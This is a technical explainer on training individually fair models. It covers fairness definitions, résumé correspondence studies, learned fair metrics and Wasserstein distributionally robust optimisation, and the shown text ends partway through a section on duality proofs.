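# Training Individually Fair Models with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimisation

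## Similar people, similar treatment, and distances between populations

Individual fairness requires a machine learning model to treat people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. In hiring, two equally qualified applicants should get the same score from a résumé-screening system even if one is named Emily and the other Lakisha. Group fairness, by contrast, compares statistics such as acceptance rates between demographic groups. One family of methods enforces individual fairness during training with tools from robust optimisation. The developer defines a distance between people that ignores sensitive attributes, such as gender or race, that should not affect the outcome. An adversary then makes changes to the training data that are small under that distance, and the model is trained to perform well even under the worst of these changes.

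The idea of changing only the sensitive part of a person's record to see whether the decision changes predates its use in machine learning. Economists call such an experiment a correspondence study. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They usually sent two stronger and two weaker résumés per advertisement, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively African American name and the other a distinctively white one. Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for the others. That is 50% more callbacks, about the same advantage as eight extra years of work experience. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate for white names from 8.5% to nearly 11%, but for African American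 names only from 6.2% to 6.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random, so nothing else on the résumés can explain the gap. They also point out the experiment's limits. A name only suggests race, some employers may not notice it, and the experiment measured callbacks rather than job offers or wages.

An employer in such a study sees each résumé under only one name. A screening model can score the same résumé under both names, so an auditor can observe the effect on each applicant. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, base their model audit on the correspondence study. They search for inputs that are comparable to the real ones but on which the model does badly. Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SENSEI*, write the name swap as a function T, which changes the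 name on a résumé x, and count how often the decisions on x and T(x) differ. This measure is stricter than the gap in callback rates. If the swap helps ten people and harms ten others, twenty decisions change but the callback rates stay equal.

### The definition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the principle into an inequality. In the notation that later papers use, it reads:

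d_y(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ L · d_x(x, x′) for all x and x′

Here x and x′ are the records of two people, each a list of features such as education and experience. The model is h, and h(x) is its output for the first person, for instance the probability of an interview. The fair metric d_x is a distance between people that is small when they differ only in ways that should not affect the output. The distance d_y compares outputs, and for two probabilities it can be their absolute difference. The constant L is the most the output may change per unit of distance between people. If L = 2 and two applicants are 0.05 apart, their interview probabilities may differ by at most 0.1. If the distance between them is zero, they must receive the same output.

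Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It restricts a model very little until someone fixes both L and the scale of d_x, since a large enough L permits almost any difference in treatment.

The original version, by Dwork and colleagues, has no L. The classifier assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and two people's distributions may differ by no more than the distance between the people. Probabilities let the chance of an interview rise gradually from one applicant to the next, whereas a fixed cut-off gives an interview to the applicant just above it and none to the applicant just below, however close the two are. A classifier that treats everyone identically always meets the condition, even if it rejects every applicant, so the condition does not guarantee a useful model. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the classifier with the smallest expected loss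 among those that meet the condition.

All of this assumes that the similarity metric is available. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to be public and open to revision, perhaps set by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation, and they considered its availability one of the hardest parts of their framework. Yurochkin and colleagues call two people separated by a small distance d_x "comparable" rather than similar, because they may well differ in gender or race.

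### Group statistics and deleted columns

Group fairness needs no such metric. Its most common form, demographic parity, requires the same share of positive decisions in each group. Other forms compare error rates, such as the share of qualified people whom the model rejects. Anyone with the model's outputs, the true outcomes and the group labels can compute these figures. In *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) say that individual fairness has been less common in applied work because similarity is hard to specify.

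But two groups can have the same average outcome even when similar individuals are treated differently. *Everything is Relative* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Santorella and Brown, 2021) describes a hypothetical college that takes applicants from two schools. The college admits each applicant from School A with probability 25%, whatever their grades, and admits exactly the top quarter of applicants from School B by grades. Both schools have an admission rate of 25%, so the college satisfies demographic parity. Yet the best student at School A has a 25% chance of admission, while an equally good student at School B is certain to get in. If d_x compares grades and ignores the school, the distance between these two students is zero but their outputs differ by 0.75, which violates the inequality for every value of L.

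Individual fairness does not guarantee equal group rates either. Dwork and colleagues describe a population in which nearly all members of a minority fall into a cluster with low credit scores. A lender can treat everyone within each cluster alike, as individual fairness requires, and still show most of the minority the worse loan offer. The two requirements can also conflict. Equal acceptance rates may require a different threshold for each group, and then two nearly identical people in different groups can receive different decisions.

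Researchers call deleting the sensitive column from the data "fairness through unawareness". The standard objection to this seemingly simpler remedy, given in *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), is that permitted features such as zip codes can correlate strongly with ethnicity. The fictitious résumés had no column for race, but the names conveyed it, and addresses and schools could still convey some of it if the names were removed. Dwork and colleagues call this redundant encoding, and note that it can have a discriminatory effect without anyone knowing it exists. For example, months of online activity may reveal a person's group even after the site deletes the relevant field from their profile.

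Ignoring group membership can also cause errors. In another of their examples, the most talented students in one community go into engineering, while the most talented students elsewhere go into finance. A recruiter unaware of this who selects for economics picks the wrong members of the first community. Judging which people are comparable may therefore require looking at the attribute that the decision should ignore.

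### Average loss and worst-case loss

A loss function ℓ(h(x), y) measures how wrong the prediction h(x) is, given the label y, the answer recorded in the data. For yes-or-no tasks, a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the recorded answer. If the data list an applicant as qualified, the loss is about 0.11 when the model assigns "qualified" a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 when it assigns 0.1.

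Empirical risk is the average loss over the n people in the training data, (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(x_i), y_i), or equivalently the expected loss under the empirical distribution P_n, which places a mass of 1/n on each person. Ordinary training minimises this average, which can be small even when the loss is large for a few people. If 95 people have a loss of 0.1 and five have a loss of 2, the average is still below 0.2. Yurochkin and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy dataset that has an underrepresented minority. Logistic regression, a simple model with a straight decision boundary, tilts the boundary in the majority's favour and performs poorly on the minority. If the labels record biased decisions, a model can also lower its empirical risk by reproducing the bias.

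*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes adversarial examples as "perturbations of existing data points" designed to mislead a model. In image recognition, the change is typically too small for a person to notice, but many tiny changes can add up. If a linear score has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.1, shifting every feature by 0.01 in the harmful direction moves the score by 1, which may be enough to reverse the decision.

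Adversarial training replaces each person's loss with the worst loss that any allowed change u to their record can produce. The developer minimises (1/n) Σ max ℓ(h(x_i + u), y_i), where the maximum is over u. In practice, training alternates between finding harmful changes for the current model and updating the model on the altered records with their original labels. The allowed set is usually a small ball, so that, for instance, no feature may move by more than a fixed amount. Yurochkin and colleagues keep this procedure but redefine which changes count as small. They treat a change of name as small, however many numbers it shifts in the record, and a change of qualifications as large. A model that relies on names will then have high losses on the altered records, so training reduces that reliance.

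### Moving one population into another

The training scheme above sets the same limit on change for every person. An auditor may prefer a single limit for the whole population, so that more of the change can be concentrated where the model is weakest. This requires a distance between distributions, which optimal transport provides. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) traces the field to a memoir that Gaspard Monge submitted to the Académie des Sciences in 1781. Kuhn and colleagues explain optimal transport as finding the least effort needed to reshape one pile of sand into another.

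A plan for the move is called a coupling. For distributions P and Q over a finite set of records, it is a table Π whose entry Π(x, x′) gives the mass that travels from x to x′. Each row must add up to the mass that P has at x, and each column to the mass that Q needs at x′. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest such plan:

W(P, Q) = min over all couplings Π of Σ d(x, x′) · Π(x, x′)

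Suppose that P has all its mass at 0, and Q has half at 0 and half at 1. The only plan for turning P into Q leaves half the mass at 0 and moves the other half to 1, so the average distance moved is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If P and Q both have half their mass at 0 and half at 1, there are many plans. Swapping the two halves moves the mass an average distance of 1, and leaving everything in place moves it 0. The distance between P and Q is the smallest average, which is 0.

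*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) proves that, for two samples with the same number of equally weighted people, at least one optimal transport plan is a one-to-one matching. The Wasserstein distance between the samples is then the average distance between partners in the best matching. Some papers use the squared distance instead. Moving half the mass by 0.1 contributes 0.05 if distance is used and 0.005 if squared distance is used, so a budget is hard to interpret without knowing which one it refers to.

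Dwork and colleagues used the same quantity, under the name earthmover distance, to work out when individual fairness implies group fairness. If a classifier satisfies their condition, with the distance between outputs measured as the difference in acceptance probability, then any two people's acceptance probabilities differ by at most the distance between those people. The members of two groups can be paired so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. This average is the earthmover distance between the groups, so their acceptance rates differ by at most that amount. Two groups that lie 0.03 apart can therefore differ by no more than three percentage points. If they lie 0.6 apart, the guarantee is nearly worthless because it allows a gap of 60 points. The bound cannot be improved when no two people are more than 1 apart, since some classifier then meets the condition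 and reaches the bound exactly.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the worst expected loss over a set of distributions, whereas ordinary training minimises the loss on the data alone. One way to define the set is by reweighting the data, which only changes how much each person in the sample counts. A Wasserstein set contains all distributions within a given transport budget of the data, so it also lets mass move to records that nobody in the sample has. For example, if the sample contains Emily's résumé but no equivalent one from Lakisha, a Wasserstein set can include distributions that move Emily's mass to the same résumé under Lakisha's name, which reweighting cannot do.

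Gao and Kleywegt (2016) use photographs to demonstrate a second weakness of reweighting in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*. They compare the distribution of grey levels in a copy of an image that has lost some contrast with the distributions in the original and in a version too dark to make out. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure for reweighting, the dark version is 2.33 from the copy and the original is 5.05, so any set of distributions around the copy that is wide enough to include the original also includes the dark version. The Wasserstein distance is 84.0 for the dark version and 30.7 for the original, because it takes into account how far apart two shades of grey are.

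That underlying distance is obvious for grey levels but not for people. Under ordinary Euclidean distance on the features of a résumé, changing the name can move the résumé as far as removing a degree, and an adversary limited only by total distance could make either change.

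## Deciding which differences between people should not count

A fair metric for hiring should make a change of name cost nothing, while the loss of a degree costs as much as before. The usual way to build one is to start from Euclidean distance and cancel the cost of movement in chosen directions. If each record is a list of numbers, the metric is

d_x(x, x′)² = (x − x′)ᵀ Σ (x − x′)

where the matrix Σ sets the price of each kind of difference. Statisticians call this a Mahalanobis distance. When Σ is the identity matrix I, it is ordinary Euclidean distance. A diagonal Σ gives each feature its own weight, and a full matrix can also put a price on combinations of features.

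Yurochkin and colleagues choose Σ = I − P. Here P is the projector onto the sensitive subspace, which contains the directions along which a change should cost nothing. Applied to the difference between two people, P returns the part that lies in the subspace, so I − P returns the part that counts. (Where they first state the formula, a misprint puts a square on the left and a square root on the right. Their appendix has the correct version.)

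Suppose there are two features and one sensitive direction, a = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The method measures a difference between two people by taking its dot product with a, subtracting that multiple of a from the difference, and computing the length of what remains.

| Difference | Dot product with a | What remains | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (4, −3) | 5 |
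| (5, 0) | 3 | (3.2, −2.4) | 4 |

All three differences have a Euclidean length of 5. The first runs entirely along a, so its length under the fair metric is 0. The second is at right angles to a, so its length stays 5. The third changes only the first feature, and its length falls to 4 because part of the change runs along a.

Two people who differ by (3, 4) are at distance zero from each other, so individual fairness requires the same output for both. A linear score, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, meets this requirement only if its weights are at right angles to (3, 4). Weights of 4 and −3 meet it, because 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0, but weights of 1 and 0 give the two people scores that differ by 3.

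### Directions from a list and from a classifier

The simplest way to choose the sensitive directions is to ask an expert. In one task, Yurochkin and colleagues train a network to tell positive words from negative ones, and want it to give every personal name the same score. The network receives each word as an embedding, a list of 300 numbers derived from the contexts in which the word appears. The expert supplies 94 names, and their embeddings become the sensitive directions. The projection turns each one into zero, so any two of the names are at distance zero. Yurochkin and colleagues warn that such a specific list may not work in other cases. When they tested this on sentences about Italian and Mexican food, a metric learned from a broader set of names did better.

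For tabular data, an expert can point to the columns for gender and race, but other columns may reveal the same information. Yurochkin and colleagues therefore train a classifier to predict the sensitive attribute K from the record x. With k groups, this is a softmax regression:

P(K = l | x) = exp(a_l·x + b_l) / Σ_m exp(a_m·x + b_m)

Each group l has a weight vector a_l and a constant b_l, and the weight vectors together span the sensitive subspace. Changing a person's features at right angles to all of these vectors does not affect the classifier's prediction. A change along them can make the person look more like a member of another group, so it should not count. With two groups, a single weight vector is enough and the classifier is a logistic regression.

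They apply this to Adult, a public dataset of about 45,000 people, where the task is to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. They set the gender column to zero and train a logistic regression to predict gender from the other features, which include occupation, weekly hours and marital status. The sensitive subspace is the span of this learned direction, the gender column and the race column. They do not learn a similar direction for race, so the metric does not specifically discount differences in features that correlate with race.

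The developer needs the sensitive attribute for only a small part of the data, and only to build the metric. Training and using the final model do not require it, which helps where privacy rules restrict access. If the attribute is not categorical, another regression model can replace the softmax.

### Groups of comparable examples

A developer who has no record of the sensitive attribute can still learn the subspace from examples that ought to count as alike. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, call their version of this method FACE. It rests on a factor model:

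φ_i = A u_i + B v_i + ε_i

Here φ_i is the embedding of example i, u_i holds its sensitive attributes, v_i holds the attributes relevant to the task, and ε_i is noise. Nobody observes u_i or v_i directly. The columns of the matrix A span the sensitive subspace, and the method estimates that span in four steps:

1. Collect groups whose members have nearly the same relevant attributes, such as "king" and "queen", or a long list of first names.
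2. Subtract the group's average from each member. The relevant part B v_i nearly cancels, so what remains is mostly sensitive variation and noise.
3. Find the k directions along which the remainders vary most.
4. Make these directions perpendicular and of length 1, place them in the columns of a matrix Q, and set Σ = I − QQᵀ.

For "king" and "queen", the second step removes what the words share, such as royalty, and leaves each word with half the difference between them, with opposite signs. In their experiment on names, Yurochkin and colleagues used about 11,000 baby names from New York City and kept the top 50 directions. Only 32 of these names were among the 94 they used to evaluate the model.

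Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the estimated Σ. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number n of comparable pairs grows. The other part stays at 1/(r − 1) however large n is, where r compares the variance along the weakest sensitive direction with the largest variance that relevant differences and noise produce in any direction. This part is 0.1 when r is 11 and rises to 1 when r is 2, at which point the bound is uninformative because two projectors can never differ by more than 1 on this measure. So a developer with badly matched groups cannot fix the problem by collecting more groups like them, and the remaining error also weakens later guarantees about the wider population.

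Their second method, EXPLORE, is meant for messier data. A person marks pairs of examples as comparable or not. EXPLORE models the probability of "comparable" as 2/(1 + exp(d²)), where d is the distance between the two examples. The probability is 1 at distance zero, about 0.54 when d² is 1 and about 0.09 when d² is 3. The algorithm then uses gradient steps to search for the Σ that makes the recorded answers most likely, and after each step it moves Σ to the nearest matrix that never produces a negative squared distance. EXPLORE does not need every pair to be well matched, but it extracts less information than FACE from a large, clean group. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE when such groups exist, as with names, and EXPLORE when people disagree more about what is comparable.

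### Asking which of two people is closer

Many people find it hard to say how similar two patients or applicants are, and easier to say which of two candidates is more like a third. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn the metric from answers of this second kind. They assume that a judge asked whether person i is closer to j or to k will choose k with probability

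exp(d²(i, j)) / (exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. If the squared distances are 3 to j and 1 to k, the judge picks k about 88% of the time. If the distances are equal, the judge picks at random. Under this model the judge sometimes makes mistakes, and makes them more often when the two distances are similar.

The algorithm looks for a Mahalanobis matrix that makes the answers likely. Plain gradient descent might settle on a poor solution, because the problem has a complicated shape far from the true matrix. Olson and colleagues therefore compute a rough estimate first. For each person, they set up a random walk over the others that spends more time at people whom the judges consider farther away. They estimate the distances from the walk's long-run frequencies, then use an eigenvector calculation to turn these estimates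 into a starting matrix. From there, gradient descent provably approaches the true matrix. After T steps with n people, the error is at most a constant times e^(−T) + 1/n.

Olson and colleagues used simulated answers in their experiments, not human judges. They drew a "true" metric at random, simulated the answers from the Bradley-Terry model, and included each possible question with probability one half. For their synthetic datasets of 120 people, this comes to about 840,000 answers, far more than a panel of experts could give. The results show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold and it has many answers to learn from.

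They also trained classifiers to be fair under the estimated metric and measured their fairness under the true one. To get their main score, they let an adversary move people a small distance, divided the model's loss after the move by its loss before, and averaged these ratios. The scores under the two metrics differed by less than 1% on 13 of 14 datasets, and by 6.2% on the last. On most of the datasets both scores were very close to 1, so the adversary barely raised the loss under either metric. A model that hardly reacts to small changes of any kind would score close to 1 under both metrics even if the estimate were poor, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the estimate than it seems.

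Scores for the worst-treated pair agreed much less. For every pair of people, Olson and colleagues divided the difference in the model's output by the distance between the two people, and took the largest result. This is the smallest constant L for which the original definition of individual fairness holds on those people. On data about credit card defaults, it was 2.47 under the estimated metric, 160% higher than the 0.95 under the true one. On one synthetic dataset, the estimated metric made the model look fairer than it was, giving 13.6 instead of 26.1. Olson and colleagues consider this measure unstable, because a tiny error in a small distance can change the ratio a lot. That is a good reason to prefer the average in an experiment, but the original definition has to hold for every pair.

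### Who decides, and whether people agree

All these methods need someone to say what makes people comparable. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a hiring example in which one applicant has a bachelor's degree, another has a master's degree, and both have a year of experience. A company that has not thought about this beforehand will struggle to say whether the first applicant is closer to the second than to a third, and by how much. According to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), choosing a similarity metric may require sociologists and legal scholars as well as specialists in the task.

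*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) asked 20 Americans who had served on juries to assess 200 real defendants from Florida. Participants differed widely in how often they granted bail to defendants they thought "extremely likely" to reoffend. One granted it to 76.5% of such defendants, while at least one other granted it to none. They disagreed about what to do with a given risk, so the result bears on the metric only indirectly, but a metric learned from bail decisions would depend heavily on whom the developer asked.

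Wang and colleagues fitted Mahalanobis metrics to the participants' risk ratings. These metrics predicted unseen ratings only slightly better than Euclidean distance did, but they were clearly better at ordering comparisons. In another test, on scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that US judges use in bail decisions, the best learned metric's error rate on comparisons was two to five percentage points lower than that of Euclidean distance. This difference is about the size of the variation between their repeated runs, though Wang and colleagues call it a large margin.

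In the second study, *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) asked directly which attributes should count. They showed 234 participants 14 pairs of defendants from Maryland. Each pair had very similar criminal histories, but a model had rated one defendant "low-risk" and the other "high-risk". Some participants saw only the criminal histories, while others also saw race, sex or age. If seeing an attribute made people more willing to accept the different ratings, the metric should arguably leave that attribute out.

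Participants called the different ratings fair 54.0% of the time when they saw only criminal histories, 54.2% with sex, 55.9% with race and 58.5% with age. None of these differences was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the metric should take age and sex into account and ignore race. For age, they rely partly on participants' written comments and partly on US law, under which courts scrutinise distinctions by age less strictly than those by race or sex. Participants' answers alone do not support treating the three attributes differently. In more than half of their answers, participants accepted opposite ratings for defendants whom the similarity function scored as nearly identical, so people often disagree with such a function even when it uses only criminal history.

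Mukherjee and colleagues reply that people agree about fairness more often than they disagree, and that a metric can at least encode the points of agreement. A result from Nguyen and colleagues supports them. Only 6.0% of participants thought that a risk model should use race as an input, compared with 17.5% for sex, 35.5% for age and 91.5% for criminal history. A metric that ignores race would have broad support, but people would disagree more about whether it should ignore age.

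Dwork and colleagues, who wanted the metric to be public, point out that institutions already use similarity metrics without calling them that, for example in credit scores and college admissions. Yurochkin and Sun describe several methods that need no metric, only an oracle that flags pairs of people whom the model has treated unfairly, though someone still has to decide which pairs to flag.

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that individual fairness has a more basic problem than a lack of consensus. It cannot serve as a definition of fairness, because nobody can build the metric without first deciding which differences it is fair to consider. For example, a university that believes admission tests underestimate Black applicants might treat a Black applicant with a score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Another university might use race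 to predict who will succeed in a racist environment, and reject Black applicants for that reason. Both can choose a metric under which they treat similar people similarly.

Fleisher also criticises Yurochkin and colleagues directly, arguing that requiring the same output whenever someone's race changes rules out corrective policies like the first university's and gives up the "awareness" that Dwork and colleagues wanted. This is true if the race column is itself a sensitive direction, as it is in Yurochkin and colleagues' Adult experiment. But the Mahalanobis form also allows a sensitive direction that combines changes in several features, and causal models offer a way to work out such combinations. If the only sensitive direction combines a change from white to Black with a fall of 150 points, the two applicants in Fleisher's example are at distance zero, while applicants who differ only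 in race are not. The developer must then leave the race column out of the list of sensitive directions, because if both directions are in the subspace, so is every difference in test scores, and the metric will ignore test scores even between two applicants of the same race.

Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common scale. An admissions officer may be unable to choose between a gifted musician and a gifted chemist, and may still be unable to after learning that the musician's grades are slightly better than they seemed. A distance cannot represent this because it is a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, for instance, can represent this indecision only as two equal distances, which any small improvement would make unequal.

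### What a flat subspace leaves in and takes out

A projection can remove only linear directions. Suppose the women in a dataset work either short hours in sales or long hours in nursing, and the men work either long hours in sales or short hours in nursing. Neither hours nor occupation alone predicts gender, so a logistic regression on the two columns finds no direction to remove. A neural network can still learn to predict gender from the combination.

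Linear traces of the group can remain even after the developer removes the direction that a logistic regression uses to predict it. Suppose that two features are each 1 higher on average for one group, with a variance of 1 for the first feature and 4 for the second, and no correlation within groups. The regression will rely more on the less noisy feature, with weights in the ratio 4 to 1. Removing that direction leaves the combination x₁ − 4x₂, on which the groups still differ by 3 on average. The developer can run the regression again on what is left and remove another direction, but in this example that would leave nothing.

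Mukherjee and colleagues address curved patterns by measuring distance between embeddings instead of raw features. The later layers of a trained neural network often turn curved patterns in the raw data into roughly straight ones, which a projection can then remove. Because this depends on the embedding, they tested their metrics on word embeddings, checking for associations such as European-American names being closer to pleasant words than African-American names are. With ordinary distance, all seven unwanted associations they examined were statistically significant. EXPLORE and the 50-direction version of FACE each made five of the seven insignificant, whereas two earlier methods for debiasing embeddings left all seven significant.

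Neither metric removed the association of mathematics with male terms and the arts with female terms. Under FACE, the effect size fell only from 1.50 to 1.16. The cause may be a missing direction rather than a curved pattern, because both metrics learned from names as their only examples of comparable words. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest adding groups of gendered words to these examples.

But removing more directions makes the metric more likely to leave out something relevant. In the factor model, the distance depends on (I − P)B, so a relevant attribute has no effect on the distance if its column in B lies inside the sensitive subspace. More often, the column will lie partly inside, and the attribute will count for less than it should, like the difference (5, 0) in the earlier example. On Adult, if women in the data work fewer hours, the learned gender direction will give some weight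 to hours. The metric will then understate a difference in hours between any two people, including two men.

The word tests are somewhat reassuring about the loss of relevant information. Three of them measured harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, and all three remained significant under the learned metrics. The association for flowers and insects weakened from 1.58 to 1.27 under FACE with 50 directions, while the other two became slightly stronger. That loss is small, but first names have little to do with flowers, whereas gender in an income dataset is correlated with hours and occupation. A developer therefore has to check how much relevant information is lost in each task.

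### Judges who share a bias

If judges make independent mistakes, averaging the answers of more judges reduces the error. The average of 100 judges typically has a tenth of the error of a single judge. Fleisher objects that human biases are often systematic. If every judge places women 0.2 too far from equally qualified men, the average will also be wrong by 0.2, however many judges there are. The convergence result of Olson and colleagues does not solve this problem, because the "true" metric in their theorem is whatever metric generates the judges' answers, so the algorithm will learn any bias the judges share.

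The same can happen without any judges. When Mukherjee and colleagues applied EXPLORE to the Adult dataset, they marked two people as comparable if they had different genders and fell in the same income bracket, and as incomparable if their brackets differed. An underpaid woman may therefore count as incomparable to an equally qualified man who is fairly paid. The researchers also projected out a direction that predicts gender, which may undo part of this effect.

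A list of names leaves less room for such errors because the expert makes one general decision, that names should not matter, and never has to compare individual people. Most tasks have no equally simple rule. Fleisher therefore recommends using learned metrics together with group statistics, which can reveal biases that appear only in the aggregate. If a metric places women too far from equally qualified men, a model can treat the women worse without violating individual fairness under that metric, but the difference may still show up in acceptance rates.

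## The worst case within a Wasserstein ball

The fair metric compares two people, but the training scheme needs a distance between whole datasets. Yurochkin and colleagues obtain one by using the squared fair metric as the transport cost. A record now consists of a person's features x and label y, and moving a unit of mass from (x, y) to (x′, y′) costs

c = d_x(x, x′)² if y = y′, and c = ∞ if y ≠ y′

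The fair Wasserstein distance W(P, Q) is the Wasserstein distance under this cost. Suppose two datasets contain the same 50 résumés with the same labels, but the first uses white names and the second uses African American names. If changing a name counts as a distance of 0, the distance between the datasets is zero. If five résumés in the second dataset are also missing a degree, and losing a degree counts as a distance of 1, the distance between the datasets is 5/50 × 1² = 0.1.

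### What the label rule assumes

Changing a label has infinite transport cost, so the adversary can change a person's features but not their label. Without this restriction, the adversary could raise the loss of even a perfectly fair model by relabelling qualified applicants as unqualified. This restriction relies on the recorded label being correct for the person and for every comparable version of them.

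Labels that record past discrimination violate this assumption. Suppose an employer's files contain two résumés that differ only in the name, and the employer marked Emily's "hire" and Lakisha's "reject" for that reason alone. *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* (Xue, Yurochkin and Sun, 2020), like the cost above, counts two records as similar only if they share a label, so these two are infinitely far apart. The adversary can swap the names but cannot change the labels. A model that ignores names must give both résumés the same probability of "hire". Its average loss on the pair is lowest, at about 0.69, when that probability is 0.5. Training against this adversary discourages the model from preferring Emily, but it gives the unfair rejection as much weight as the other label. If the files contain only Lakisha's résumé, the model learns to reject it under both names.

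### The ball and its budget

The Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution P with W(P, P_n) ≤ ε, where P_n is the training or audit data. Yurochkin and colleagues call a model distributionally robustly fair (DRF) if its expected loss stays below a tolerance δ everywhere in this ball:

max over P with W(P, P_n) ≤ ε of E_P[ℓ(h(x), y)] ≤ δ

Unlike the original definition of individual fairness, DRF compares the model's output on an altered record with the label rather than with the output on the original record, so it requires accuracy as well as equal treatment. A model that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 treats all people alike, but its loss is 0.69 on every dataset, so it fails DRF at any tolerance below 0.69. Xue and colleagues subtract the ordinary loss from the worst-case loss, which leaves only the increase in loss that the adversary can cause.

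Because the cost is a squared distance, a radius of 0.1 in papers that use plain distance corresponds to ε = 0.01 here.

The budget limits the average cost over the whole dataset, and the adversary decides how to divide it. With 100 people and ε = 0.01, the squared distances may add up to 1, which allows any of these moves:

| Number of people moved | Distance each of them moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
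| 4 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.1 |

One person can move further in a larger dataset. With 10,000 people and the same ε, a single person could move a distance of up to 10 if no one else moved.

Adversarial training usually sets the same limit on how far each person can move, while a Wasserstein ball limits the average across people, and the results can be very different. Suppose a model classifies 100 people correctly, and they lie 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 10 from its decision boundary under the fair metric. The loss is 1 for anyone who reaches the boundary and 0 for everyone else. If nobody may move more than 0.1, only the nearest person reaches it, and the worst-case error rate is 1%. If the limit is instead an average squared distance of ε = 0.01, the squared distances can add up to 1 across the 100 people. The adversary moves the nearest people first, as Gao and Kleywegt describe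 for losses of this kind. Moving the nearest six uses 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.91 of that total. Moving the seventh would use 0.49, so the remaining 0.09 is enough to move about 18% of that person's mass. The worst-case error rate is then 6.18%.

With an average budget, the adversary can therefore find weaknesses near the boundary that it would miss under a uniform limit. But the loss is also averaged, which can hide serious harm to a few people. If changing the name on one résumé out of 10,000 raises its loss from 0.1 to 5, the change uses none of the adversary's budget but raises the average loss by only about 0.0005. Yurochkin and colleagues therefore stress that their audit detects only aggregate violations of individual fairness. A low tolerance does limit how many people can be affected. If the loss is never negative and the worst-case average is at most 0.1, no more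 than one person in ten can have a comparable version with a loss above 1. Setting a separate limit on each person's movement could still hide serious harm to a few people, because the losses would still be averaged over everyone.

### Replacing the budget with a price

The ball contains infinitely many distributions, so nobody can find the worst one by checking them one at a time. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, turn the search into a problem with one unknown number, the multiplier λ, which is a penalty per unit of movement.

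Let Π(i, x) be the mass that the adversary moves from person i to the features x, and let ℓ_i(x) be the model's loss at x with person i's label. The adversary chooses Π to maximise Σ Π(i, x) ℓ_i(x). The masses for each person must add up to 1/n, and the sum of squared distances weighted by mass, Σ Π(i, x) d_x(x_i, x)², must not exceed ε.

Take any plan within the budget and any price λ ≥ 0. The unspent part of the budget cannot be negative, so adding λ times that part cannot lower the total:

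Σ Π(i, x) ℓ_i(x) ≤ Σ Π(i, x) ℓ_i(x) + λ(ε − Σ Π(i, x) d_x(x_i, x)²)

Collecting the terms that involve Π turns the right-hand side into

λε + Σ Π(i, x) [ℓ_i(x) − λ d_x(x_i, x)²]

For each person, the expression in square brackets is at most its largest value over all x. Since each person's masses add up to 1/n, the whole sum is at most

λε + (1/n) Σ_i max over x of [ℓ_i(x) − λ d_x(x_i, x)²]

This is an upper bound on the worst-case loss for every λ. Blanchet and Murthy prove that the lowest of these bounds is exact:

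max over P with W(P, P_n) ≤ ε of E_P[ℓ] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + (1/n) Σ_i max over x of [ℓ_i(x) − λ d_x(x_i, x)²] }

If no largest value exists, "max" stands for the least upper bound. The right-hand side is the dual problem, which replaces one search over distributions with a separate search for each person, linked only by a shared dual variable. These searches are still hard when the model is a neural network, so training relies on gradient methods.

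The example with 100 people confirms the formula. Moving the seventh person to the boundary adds 1 error at a transport cost of 0.49, so the adversary is indifferent to the move when λ = 1/0.49, or about 2.04. Then λε is 0.0204, the six nearest people contribute (6 − 2.04 × 0.91)/100 = 0.0414, and everyone else contributes nothing. Adding λε to these contributions gives 0.0618, the same error rate as before.

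### Why the lowest bound is exact

*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives a short proof of duality that treats the worst-case loss as a function V(ε) of the budget ε. If one plan has a transport cost of 0.01 and another has a transport cost of 0.03, the adversary can apply each to half of every person's mass. The mixture has a transport cost of 0.02, and its loss is the average of the two losses. V is therefore concave, so each further unit of budget adds no more loss than the one before.

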